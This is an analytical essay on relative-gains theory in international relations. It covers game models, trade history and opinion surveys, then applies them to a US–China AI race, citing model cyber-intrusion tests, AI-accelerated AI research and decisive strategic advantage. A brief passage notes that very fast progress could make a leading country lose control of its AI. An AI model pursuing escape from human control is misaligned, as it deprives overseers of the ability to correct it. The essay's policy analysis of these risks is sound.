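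Offensive realists reply that if restraint carries little risk, a hostile state will fake it and wait for a better moment to strike, but if it carries great risk, even a peaceful state will be too frightened to try it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd answered this with a two-round game. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested that game in a laboratory.

Each player is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting a cooperator. Both types lose 1 if they cooperate alone and get 0 if neither side cooperates. In a single round with these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate only if it thinks the other has at least an even chance of being benign.

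Splitting cooperation into two rounds, with the smaller one first, can help players who have little trust in each other. For example, each player might think there is a one-in-four chance that the other is benign. If the first round is worth less than half as much as the second, a hostile player will cooperate in the first so that it can gain more by betraying the other in the second. If the first round is worth more than the second, a benign player won't risk cooperating. Between those limits, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each learns whether the other is benign. Kydd showed that such a range exists however low the initial trust, but it can be narrow. If each player sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the second.

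The experiment partly supported Kydd's model. As he had predicted, benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model implied, and damaging competition between them remained common. Low initial trust also made cooperation considerably harder, although in theory smaller first-round stakes should have made up for it. Governments, unlike the participants, have advisers, intelligence services and years to decide. Even so, players whose interests did not conflict often failed to cooperate in a simple game, which makes it hard to treat reassurance as a reliable way to overcome fear of a rival's gains.

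### Grieco's objection

In their exchange (Grieco et al., 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what scholars can learn from different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

A model of war might leave out the threat from a rival's influence, which Grieco mentioned alongside capabilities. B might use its lead to extract concessions by threatening to cut off exports. The tolerable-gap formula can cover this case if V is the value of the concession and c is the cost to B of an embargo. If a is 1, the concession is worth 20 and the embargo costs B 2, the tolerable gap is 2/20 = 0.1. That is smaller than the 0.2 in the first row of the table, even though the prize is only a fifth as large, because an embargo costs B so much less than a war. Grieco therefore had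 a point in including influence, since relative gains may still matter when war is too costly to contemplate.

Some motives, such as citizens' simple resentment of a rival's success, would persist however high the cost of fighting, so they should be modeled as part of the state's utility function.

Powell returned to the disagreement in his 1994 review essay, suggesting in a note that one could read Grieco's formula as a reduced form, a short equation that summarises the outcome of a longer chain of causes without showing the causes themselves. He doubted that Grieco read it that way. Grieco appeared to claim that every state's utility function must include a term for relative gains, and Powell answered that this may be true of a particular model but not of all models.

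A small calculation shows what a reduced form would look like here. Suppose a crisis that neither side planned will end in a fight with probability p, whether or not A and B sign an agreement. Each unit of the gap in gains takes b off A's chance of winning the prize V. A therefore expects to lose pbV for each unit of the gap. This is exactly how Grieco's coefficient k enters his formula, so

k = pbV.

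If p is 0.25, b is 0.01 and the prize V is 100, then k is 0.25 and r is 0.2, and A would sign the opening deal. If the prize doubles to 200, r rises to a third and A is indifferent. At 400, r is 0.5 and A refuses. If B has the same fears, the zone of acceptable terms shrinks from 67% of the joint gain at a prize of 100 to 50% at 200 and 33% at 400. A larger prize can therefore raise r even though each state cares only about its own payoff.

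In the tolerable-gap version, A can ignore any lead below the threshold because B starts a fight only if it would gain from it. In this version, fights can begin by accident, so every unit of the gap counts against A. A higher cost of war then helps only if it makes governments careful enough to lower p.

### The cost of staying armed

Powell's approach also removes a contradiction from the more pessimistic kind of realism. Realists often describe anarchy as a tragedy that leaves all states worse off than they could be. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) points out that if r is 1, anarchy cannot make two rivals both worse off, because their utilities always add up to zero. If anarchy does hurt both sides, they must care at least partly about absolute gains.

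Fearon's own model explains where the losses come from. In each period, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to deter attacks and take territory, and arms also affect who gets their way on other disputed issues. Both states would save money by arming less, but below some level of arms, one of them would do better to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

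When a state arms for deterrence, the yearly expense of a large army makes peace less valuable to it, so its rival has to arm more heavily to deter it. That makes peace less valuable to the rival too, and the first state must respond. In the usual account of the security dilemma, states arm because they can't tell whether their neighbours want more territory. The cycle Fearon describes can occur even when both governments know each other's intentions, which limits what costly signals of intent can achieve.

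Arms spending narrows the tolerable gap. Suppose, in an example that is not Fearon's, that the prize is 100 and the cost is 20, as in the first row of the table, and that each side spends 10 on arms it would no longer need after a war, whoever won. Peace is now worth 40 to B instead of 50, so B gains from coercion once its lead exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.2. An agreement to arm less, as long as it stays within the war constraint, would therefore make each side safer from the other's gains in unrelated deals.

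Rising stakes have the opposite effect. In a correction to the article, Fearon wrote that if one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to arm more, at least when they also compete over other issues and choose their arms at the same time. Suppose that doubling the prize in the illustration to 200 similarly raises each side's spending on arms from 10 to 15. The doubled prize alone would cut the tolerable gap from 0.1 to 0.05, and the extra arms would cut it further, to 0.025.

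## Do governments and citizens really weigh relative gains?

Every value of r, a and c so far has been invented. Real values are difficult to obtain, because states bargain hard and subsidise their own industries whether or not they fear a rival's gains. The clearest evidence that r is above zero would be a government knowingly giving up some benefit of its own so that a rival gets less.

### Trade and technology between states

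In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco looked for relative-gains concerns between allies, where a realist would expect them to be weak. He studied the Tokyo Round, trade talks in the 1970s that produced codes on non-tariff barriers. Such barriers are obstacles to imports other than import taxes, such as awkward product standards or government preferences for buying from domestic firms. He examined how governments complied with the codes, settled disputes and wrote further rules between 1980 and 1987, concentrating on the United States and the European Community.

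Some codes worked much better than others. The same governments had signed them and expected to go on trading for decades, so that expectation couldn't explain the difference. Grieco argued that states are "defensive positionalists", which care above all about not losing ground to others. On his reading, the Community resisted stronger rules where it expected American firms to gain more, as in government purchasing.

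But European governments also bought telephone exchanges and power equipment from national manufacturers that employed many voters. If a government would have lost more in jobs and support by opening those purchases to foreign bids than it saved on price, its own gain V was negative, and it would have refused even with r at 0. Protecting domestic firms and fearing American gains both lead to refusal, so it is hard to separate the two motives using the record of the negotiations.

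Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines this question for the United States and Japan. By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan, a military ally, would overtake them in advanced industries. Mastanduno compared what American officials argued and what the government then did across three disputes.

The best-known dispute was over the FSX, a fighter aircraft that Japan wanted to develop with American help. The two governments agreed on terms in 1988, but Washington reopened them the next year to secure about 40% of the production work for American firms and to withhold some of the aircraft's software from Japan. In a dispute over satellites, the United States threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign firms bid when its government bought satellites for ordinary use.

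By contrast, the White House refused to build a large industrial programme around high-definition television, even though officials worried that a Japanese lead in television sets would spread to the computer chips they would need in large numbers. The Economic Policy Institute (1989) described a Pentagon effort, in the name of national defence, to stop the erosion of American manufacturing in chipmaking and high-definition television.

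Mastanduno found clear signs of relative-gains seeking in the government's decision-making, but these concerns did not always become policy, partly because many officials believed that the state should leave industry alone. Speeches are an uncertain guide to intentions, since the government voiced the same fear about the same country but acted on it in only some disputes.

Absolute gains can also explain his cases. Selling satellites to Japan earns American firms money. Many critics of the FSX wanted Japan to buy finished American fighters, which would have earned American firms more than joint development. Withholding software comes closest to simply denying Japan a gain, but the United States may have lost very little by doing so. None of the three disputes shows Washington accepting a large loss to hold Japan back.

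In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield avoided having to infer motives by measuring trade between major powers over the 80 years from 1905. They reasoned that trade makes both partners richer and frees resources for their armies. Because a state benefits from a stronger ally but is endangered by a stronger enemy, they expected states to trade more freely within alliances than across them. Grieco expected even allies to mind each other's gains, but Gowa and Mansfield's argument implies that close allies welcome them, which puts r below zero in the formula V − rW.

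They found that an alliance had a large and statistically significant effect on trade between two countries, and that the effect was larger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several. The second finding fits Snidal's point that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows.

It is still unclear whether the alliance caused the trade. Countries with similar governments, a common enemy or a history of contact are likely to both ally and trade with each other. Firms may also avoid trading with countries their own country might soon fight, even if no government tells them to. During the Cold War, the communist countries' planned economies would have limited their trade with the West even if nobody had worried about military power. The correlation is good evidence that security and trade go together, but weaker evidence that governments were weighing their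 rivals' gains.

Some rivals also kept trading with each other. Britain and Germany remained important customers of each other until they went to war in 1914. The United States supplied most of Japan's imported oil through the 1930s and cut it off only in the summer of 1941, a few months before Pearl Harbor. Liberman found in *Trading with the Enemy* that, before both world wars, fear of relative gains often didn't stop trade between likely enemies, even when the goods had obvious military uses.

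That doesn't mean those governments ignored relative gains. Suppose A would earn a profit of V by selling oil to B, and B would gain W from the oil. If A refuses, C will sell B the same oil. Because B gains W either way, A's utility is V − rW if it sells and −rW if it doesn't, so A should sell at any value of r. In 1941 American officials also feared that an oil embargo would drive Japan to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, which was a reason to keep selling regardless of how the profits were divided. Continued trade shows that relative gains did not decide the matter, but it is compatible with a wide range of values for r.

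### Changing the split in an experiment

Unlike historians, experimenters can change a rival's gain and leave everything else the same. Their subjects have mostly been ordinary Americans considering hypothetical agreements.

David Rousseau, whose research on relative gains included surveys and repeated games with about 500 students, asked people whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. He randomly varied whether the other country was Russia, China, Japan or Canada. He put the question to undergraduates at four American universities and, separately, to members of the public in Virginia. Respondents were more willing to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

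This ranking is odd if people worry about a partner's gain because of military danger. Russia had a nuclear arsenal that could destroy the United States, while Japan was an ally. Respondents may have been thinking of economic competition, as in the disputes Mastanduno studied. Since Rousseau changed the country but not the split, the answers may also partly reflect how much people liked each country.

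Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) varied more factors at once. Their twelve scenarios differed in how much the United States gained compared with its partner, and in whether that partner was an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. A sizable share of Americans therefore reasoned as what the researchers called intuitive neorealists. Powell's argument about constraints would lead us to expect this combination of conditions to matter, because a rich enemy is the partner best able to turn a gain into weapons.

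Mutz and Kim, in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), ran a larger test on a random sample of Americans. They surveyed 3,170 people in October 2013 and ran the experiment on 2,350 of them that December, so that the earlier questions would not influence the later answers. Each person read about a trade policy with one of three outcomes: the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the partner gained jobs and the United States lost them, or both gained jobs.

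Respondents strongly favoured their own country. Support was 69% higher on average when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them. Only 22% supported the most lopsided version, in which one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would find one. This opposition doesn't establish rivalry, because a person who ignores foreigners altogether would also oppose the policy. With V at −1 and W at 1,000, V − rW is negative for any r of zero or more. We can infer only that the other 78% gave a foreigner's job less than a thousandth of the weight of an American's.

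The two versions in which the United States gained jobs test whether Americans weigh relative gains. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one and 2.74 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, then, support did not measurably depend on whether the partner gained or lost.

Some groups did care, however, and in opposite directions. Social dominance orientation measures how strongly someone prefers hierarchy between groups to equality. People above the median on this measure liked the policy better when the partner country lost jobs, while those below it liked the policy better when both countries gained. The half of the sample who had said in October that trade helps one country's employment and hurts the other's also preferred the partner to lose. These zero-sum beliefs were almost uncorrelated with social dominance orientation, so the two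 groups were largely different people.

In a check at the end of the experiment, people who read that both countries gained jobs thought the United States had gained less than did people who read that only the United States gained, although the stated American gain was the same. Some of the apparent concern for relative gains may therefore be a mistake about the absolute gain. Politicians who describe a deal as a win for China might exploit the same mistake.

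Another problem with Mutz and Kim's design is that when the partner loses jobs, the United States pulls ahead, but the policy also hurts people. A respondent might welcome the lead but dislike the harm, and the two reactions could cancel out. Yeung and Quek (2022) therefore tested unequal gains separately from losses to the partner. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

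Half of the scenarios concerned removing limits on imports from either China or an unnamed "Country X". All participants who read these scenarios were told that both countries' citizens would be better off, and some were also told that the foreigners would gain significantly more. This added information lowered average support, on a scale from 0 to 6, by 0.71 points when the partner was China and by 0.29 when it was Country X.

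The fall for China is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the fall for Country X is less certain (p = 0.08). The gap between 0.71 and 0.29 may reflect the extra weight Americans give to a rival's gain, but a rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people mind when China gains more, but only suggestive evidence that they mind more because it is China.

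In the other scenarios, import limits would help Americans and hurt the foreigners. Some respondents learned that the foreigners would lose much more than Americans would gain. If r is above zero, a bigger loss for the rival makes V − rW larger, so support should have risen. But support fell by 0.80 for Country X and by 0.57 for China.

When respondents explained their answers, the share who mentioned the welfare of others rose by 16 percentage points in the Chinese version, and the share who gave selfish reasons fell by the same amount. There was no matching rise in fear of retaliation. Some respondents may have objected that the policy destroyed more than it created. Whatever their reasons, a single fixed r does not describe them, because they acted as if r were positive when the rival gained and negative when their own country's policy would hurt the rival.

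This asymmetry matters for mutual restraint, which can be described either as letting a rival keep something or as both sides giving something up. But it would be rash to apply the numbers to restraint, because Yeung and Quek asked about citizens' welfare rather than national power. Someone who pictures poorer Chinese families may react differently from someone who pictures fewer Chinese missiles.

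### When a country expects to fall behind

Grieco expected declining states to be more sensitive to gaps in gains than rising ones. In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) tested a version of that claim by surveying 1,900 American and 2,494 Chinese citizens in the winter of 2020–21.

Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. One group got no further information. The others saw a graph of the two countries' economies with a forecast to 2030. Some graphs showed the respondent's country pulling further ahead of an unnamed partner, and others showed the partner overtaking it. A third type named the partner, and American and Chinese respondents both saw China overtaking the United States.

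Americans who got no information gave the agreement an average of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who expected an unnamed country to overtake them gave it 0.4, and those who expected China to do so gave it 0.1. The working paper describes these as drops of 43% and 86%, but the percentages depend on where the scale puts its zero. If the answers had run from 1 to 5, the larger drop would have been from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16%. That is still a substantial effect from reading one paragraph and seeing a graph.

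Chinese respondents were less sensitive. Expecting an unnamed partner to overtake China lowered their support by 18%, from about 0.8 to 0.7. The prospect of pulling ahead of an unnamed partner did not raise support by a statistically significant amount in either country, though it might have if r were all that mattered. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain.

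In China, support was lowest among people who had just read that China would overtake the United States, at 28% below the group with no information. Fear of decline can't explain this, because the forecast was in China's favour. They were probably reacting to the United States being named as the partner, since the trade war was still going on. Similar hostility must account for some of the American result for China, but the experiment can't show how much because no group of Americans saw China's name without a forecast.

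The graphs also showed whose economy was growing faster, not who would gain more from the agreement. A further analysis found that people who expected national decline also expected their country to lose from the international order. They could have been worried about relative position or simply have expected to be worse off. The published version (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger 2024, in *Great Power Dynamics and International Economic Cooperation*) keeps the main conclusion that citizens of a rising power support cooperation more than citizens of a declining one.

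Fear of cheating affects citizens as well. In separate experiments with 4,181 people in the two countries, Schweinberger found that rhetoric accusing the other side of breaking its trade promises had important effects on attitudes toward cooperation. An American who opposes a deal with China may therefore worry that China won't comply, rather than that it will gain more.

People can also see a country as a rival and still want to deal with it. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (May 2026) reported a national poll in which almost eight in ten Americans said China wanted to be the dominant world leader. Respondents also wanted a strong trading relationship with China, and lower tariffs to keep prices down. The governments that traded with their rivals before both world wars behaved similarly.

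In laboratory games, unlike in these surveys, people's choices affect what they earn. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a game in which power shifts from one side to the other and the declining side may start a preventive war, attacking before it becomes weaker. High costs of fighting almost eliminated such wars if the rising side's opening offer was large enough. This supports Powell's argument about the cost of fighting, although high costs alone did not make players accept a poor share.

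### What people will give up for a lead in AI

Most surveys about AI ask whether leadership matters without asking what people would give up for it. In June 2026, 43% of 3,488 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Rating it extremely or very important was more common among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people aged 65 or over (56%) than people under 30 (26%).

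RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems more hawkish than Pew's survey. Of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring, 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. But the two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest, since 77% of Pew's respondents thought US leadership was at least somewhat important.

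People can want their country to lead in AI without weighing relative gains. They may want the most advanced AI because it will bring better medicine and higher wages, and would want it just as much if no other country existed. RAND's results hint at this. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, after adjusting for sex, age and education, but they were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that views on American leadership are largely about the technology's opportunities, while worry about Chinese leadership is largely about China in general.

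The answers are more informative when a question includes a trade-off. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported a Gallup survey in which 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% also wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. At least 59% of adults must have held both majority views.

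These people's answers may have been consistent. The question about rules presented slower development as the drawback, and respondents could assume that China would slow down too or that the United States would stay ahead anyway. The question measured how people weigh one American benefit against another.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A majority chose the rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead. Republicans were less favourable than others, but even on those terms more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, a majority in another survey by the firm had supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. So voters care about relative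 position, but most rank it below safety when they have to choose.

People respond differently when a poll presents a Chinese lead as the danger. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, found that a plurality saw a greater risk to American safety in the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than in rapid AI development at home. The group concluded that this threat can weaken support for restrictions, but acknowledged that only a minority wanted rapid development.

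| Source | What the question asked people to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US leadership in AI, with no price | 43% call it extremely or very important |
| RAND | US leadership in AI, with no price | 72% rate it 6 or more out of 10 |
| Vigers and Lall | Safety and data rules against faster development | 80% keep the rules |
| Swartz | Stricter rules against a lead over China | A majority choose the rules |
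| America's New Majority Project | Danger of Chinese leadership against danger of rapid US development | A plurality fear Chinese leadership more |

The surveys used different samples and dates, so the table can't measure how much the wording matters. It does show that the surveys linked safety to different options. Gallup and Change Research asked respondents to weigh the safety that rules provide against speed or leadership, while America's New Majority Project presented Chinese leadership as a threat to safety. A respondent who wants above all to be safe could therefore pick the stricter rules in one survey and the race in another without changing preferences.

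An earlier experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), showed the same tension. Every respondent read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third also warned of such a war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

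Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so a person's support for one policy barely predicted their view of the other.

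Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the military investment statement by 27%. The article with Hawking's warning described the same danger but did not have the same effect, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the mention of war. People who read Musk's warning were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. Many of the others seem not to have noticed that spending to get ahead of a rival might make it harder to cooperate with them.

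A question about chip exports may be the closest thing to a direct test of relative gains in AI. Banning American companies from selling advanced AI chips to China gives up revenue to slow a rival down. American Compass, a conservative advocacy group, found widespread opposition to allowing these sales, among people who were otherwise divided over which technologies to trade with China. Opponents may well have r above zero, but it is also easy to oppose a sale when someone else loses the revenue.

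None of these surveys includes a mutual restraint agreement that specifies the limits on both countries and how much more one would give up than the other. Voters who would accept rules at home that leave China ahead ought to find it easier to accept rules that also bind China, though they might still refuse if they thought China would cheat.

### From citizens to governments

Public opinion matters to a government that has to win elections, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that it matters in China too. The Chinese government held a public consultation on its response to the trade war, and it has reason to avoid angering people whose living standards depend on trade. They add that a confrontational policy is hard to keep up if citizens won't bear its costs. They concede that governments don't always follow public opinion in the short run.

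American policy on AI is an example. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast in September 2026, including 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. President Trump nonetheless opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. An estimate of the government's r based on these polls would have been badly wrong.

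The gap could be reversed in another country or under another president. It arises partly because officials have intelligence reports and technical advisers that citizens lack. In Pew's survey, 36% thought that China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, while a third were not sure. A citizen who doesn't know which country is ahead has little basis for judging which would gain more from a limit on computing power.

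More importantly, surveys mostly measure tastes. They can show whether people dislike a rival's success, how much that depends on which rival is named, and how adding a sentence about safety or decline changes their answers. But a government like those in Powell's model may fear a rival's gain even if it has no dislike of the rival's success in itself. To learn whether that is happening in AI, we would have to know what a lead in AI lets a country do. Polls can record what voters believe about this, but the voters could all be wrong.

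Public opinion is better evidence of what citizens would let a government do. The American surveys suggest that a president who signed an agreement to limit AI would face a public that does not put leadership above everything else. But they also suggest that the agreement's opponents could attack it by saying that China gained more. In Yeung and Quek's experiment, a single sentence saying so lowered support for a deal that would have made Americans better off.

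## Can a lead in AI be turned into power over a rival?

AI could change how easily a lead can be turned into power over a rival, how large the prize is, and how damaging a confrontation would be. Together, these three factors determine the largest lead a country can safely let its rival have.

A large technological lead doesn't always bring much control. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe or from blockading Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe. The monopoly also ended years before many American officials had expected, partly because spies had passed the bomb's design to Moscow.

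### How much a lead improves the odds

A better AI model probably becomes an advantage fastest in cyber operations. An intelligence service can run thousands of copies of a better model the day it gets the model, whereas an army with a better tank design still has to build the tanks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network built without any deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a lead of one or two model releases, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, as Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

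The test left out some obstacles that a real attacker would meet. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An intelligence service could remove the safeguards from its own country's models, so the lack of defenders matters more than the lack of safeguards for relations between states. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought the result serious enough to urge organisations to reassess their resilience.

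Models are also becoming able to do longer tasks, which matters because a serious cyber operation takes many steps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR measured tasks by how long they take skilled people. They found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times longer or shorter.

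Breaking into a network is not enough to coerce a government. An attacker who reveals its access to make a threat gives the victim a chance to remove that access, and defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had large effects.

A lead in AI takes longer to show up in weapons than in software. *Engines of Power* (2023), by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, compares AI with electricity, which changed armies profoundly but late, largely by changing industry. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, because owners first had to redesign the factories. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the countries that gained most from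 past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technologies widely, and that often they had not invented them. If AI follows this pattern, having the best models will add little to a country's power until its firms and armed forces reorganise around them, and by then a rival may have copied the models.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, because an AI model can write much of the software that an organisation needs to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. Military planning could therefore change sooner than military production. A staff with better models might compare more plans or move supplies more efficiently within months, although commanders would still have to learn when to trust the results.

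Production may even favour the country with the weaker models. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, put the United States ahead in private investment and the number of leading models, but China ahead in robots. If a war depended on the supply of drones, a country with slightly worse models but many more automated factories might gain more military power from each advance in AI.

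A lead in AI would also have to be long, or growth would have to be very fast, for the lead to have much economic effect. Suppose B adopts every use of AI seven months after A, and the two economies are otherwise identical. If A's economy grows by 3% a year, it will be only about 1.7% larger than B's. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same delay would make A's economy more than 16% larger.

### When AI speeds up AI research

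A country with better models could also extend its lead if it can use them to improve its models faster. METR investigated this at the AI company Anthropic in 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

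METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thought its research methods would be useful to competitors.

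Suppose B follows the same path as A, seven months behind, and each one's progress doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level. A then spends seven months advancing at double speed while B continues at the old speed. When B reaches that level, A is ahead by what used to be 14 months of progress, twice its earlier lead in capability. B then speeds up too and remains seven months behind.

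B's lag in time would grow only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it from following the same path. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence for the first stage but weaker evidence for the other two, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power has not stopped progress yet, but it could still slow progress later. In that case the country with more chips would have an advantage even if both had equally good models.

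### How large the prize could be

The largest advantage a lead in AI could conceivably bring is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea prominent in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument that AI could provide such an advantage, then criticises it. On this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of thinking, could do most or all human work. Large groups of these systems would accelerate science and industry, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. If AGI also accelerated AI research, the first country to build it could get far ahead before anyone else caught up.

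If this is right, the loser could lose its independence as well as some territory or trade. A country facing that prospect could tolerate almost no lead by a rival, unless using that lead would also do the rival enormous harm.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to give a country power over a rival. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI but still be unable to defeat one that was only a step behind. If AI improves in many small steps, the leader might need to be at the thirtieth step while its rival is at the fifteenth. Very fast progress could produce a lead of that size, but it would also increase the risk that the leader loses control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. They accept that these points are not conclusive.

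In their first version of the race, a state gets a payoff of 4 if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, and 0 if it alone holds back. Because of their doubts about decisive advantage, they reduce the 4 to 3, so a state that cares only about its own payoff no longer gains by racing alone.

Even a slight concern for relative gains undoes this result. If a state subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3r, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets 0. Racing alone is therefore better for any r above zero. The two authors warn against relying on their exact numbers. If racing alone brought only 2, mutual restraint would be better for any r below a third. So rivals will prefer mutual restraint only if winning the race is worth clearly less to them in absolute terms.

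Most of AI's value may lie outside this contest. Ding and Dafoe proposed a way to separate economic value from rivalrous value in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021). In their account, an asset is strategic to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It is important to the economy or the armed forces.
- It has externalities, which are effects on others that buyers and sellers have no reason to take into account.
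- Those externalities are rivalrous, so they help one country relative to another.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors together, so an asset that scores zero on any one of them isn't strategic. A very valuable AI system that helps American and Chinese patients equally is important, but it gives neither country power over the other.

They also distinguish three ways for an asset to become strategic. An early lead can make it hard for others to enter an industry, as with jet engines, and automated AI research could give its owner this kind of advantage. A technology such as the railway can raise productivity throughout an economy, and broad adoption of AI could do the same. A country can also come to depend on a foreign supplier that might cut it off, as with oil, and importers of AI chips already face this danger.

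This distinction matters for a technology whose value is rising fast. Suppose B's gain from AI grows from 1,000 to 10,000, while the rivalrous share falls from 10% to 2%. AI has become ten times as valuable to B, but the part that threatens A has only doubled, from 100 to 200. If the rivalrous share had instead risen to 20%, that part would have grown twentyfold, to 2,000. It is uncertain how the rivalrous share is changing for AI, and estimates of AI's total economic value can't show this.

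### What it would cost to use the advantage

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that an AI lead could be decisive. Suppose B could destroy each of A's 100 nuclear warheads with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them would be only 0.6%. Even with a probability of 99% for each warhead, that chance would be only 37%. To have a 90% chance of avoiding retaliation, B would need a probability of about 99.9% for each warhead, and it could never rehearse the whole attack.

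But AI might make such an attack more feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how it could help find missiles and submarines, and how autonomous weapons could quickly strike command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. A country that merely believed its rival could do this might become more willing to launch on an ambiguous warning. Submarine-hunting AI would be unusually threatening because it would both improve the odds of a successful attack and reduce the harm the attacker could expect to suffer.

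Actions short of war are less risky to begin with. A state can steal secrets or disrupt a port with little risk that the victim will respond with nuclear weapons. The state also gains less, but as with a trade embargo, even a small lead may be worth using if the state has little to lose by using it.

The country that is behind can also make it riskier for the leader to get too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that sees its rival approaching a decisive advantage to consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on data centres. The threat of such an attack might persuade the leader to slow down, but it could also lead to a war that neither wants if either government misjudges how close the leader is to a decisive advantage.

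### How long a lead lasts

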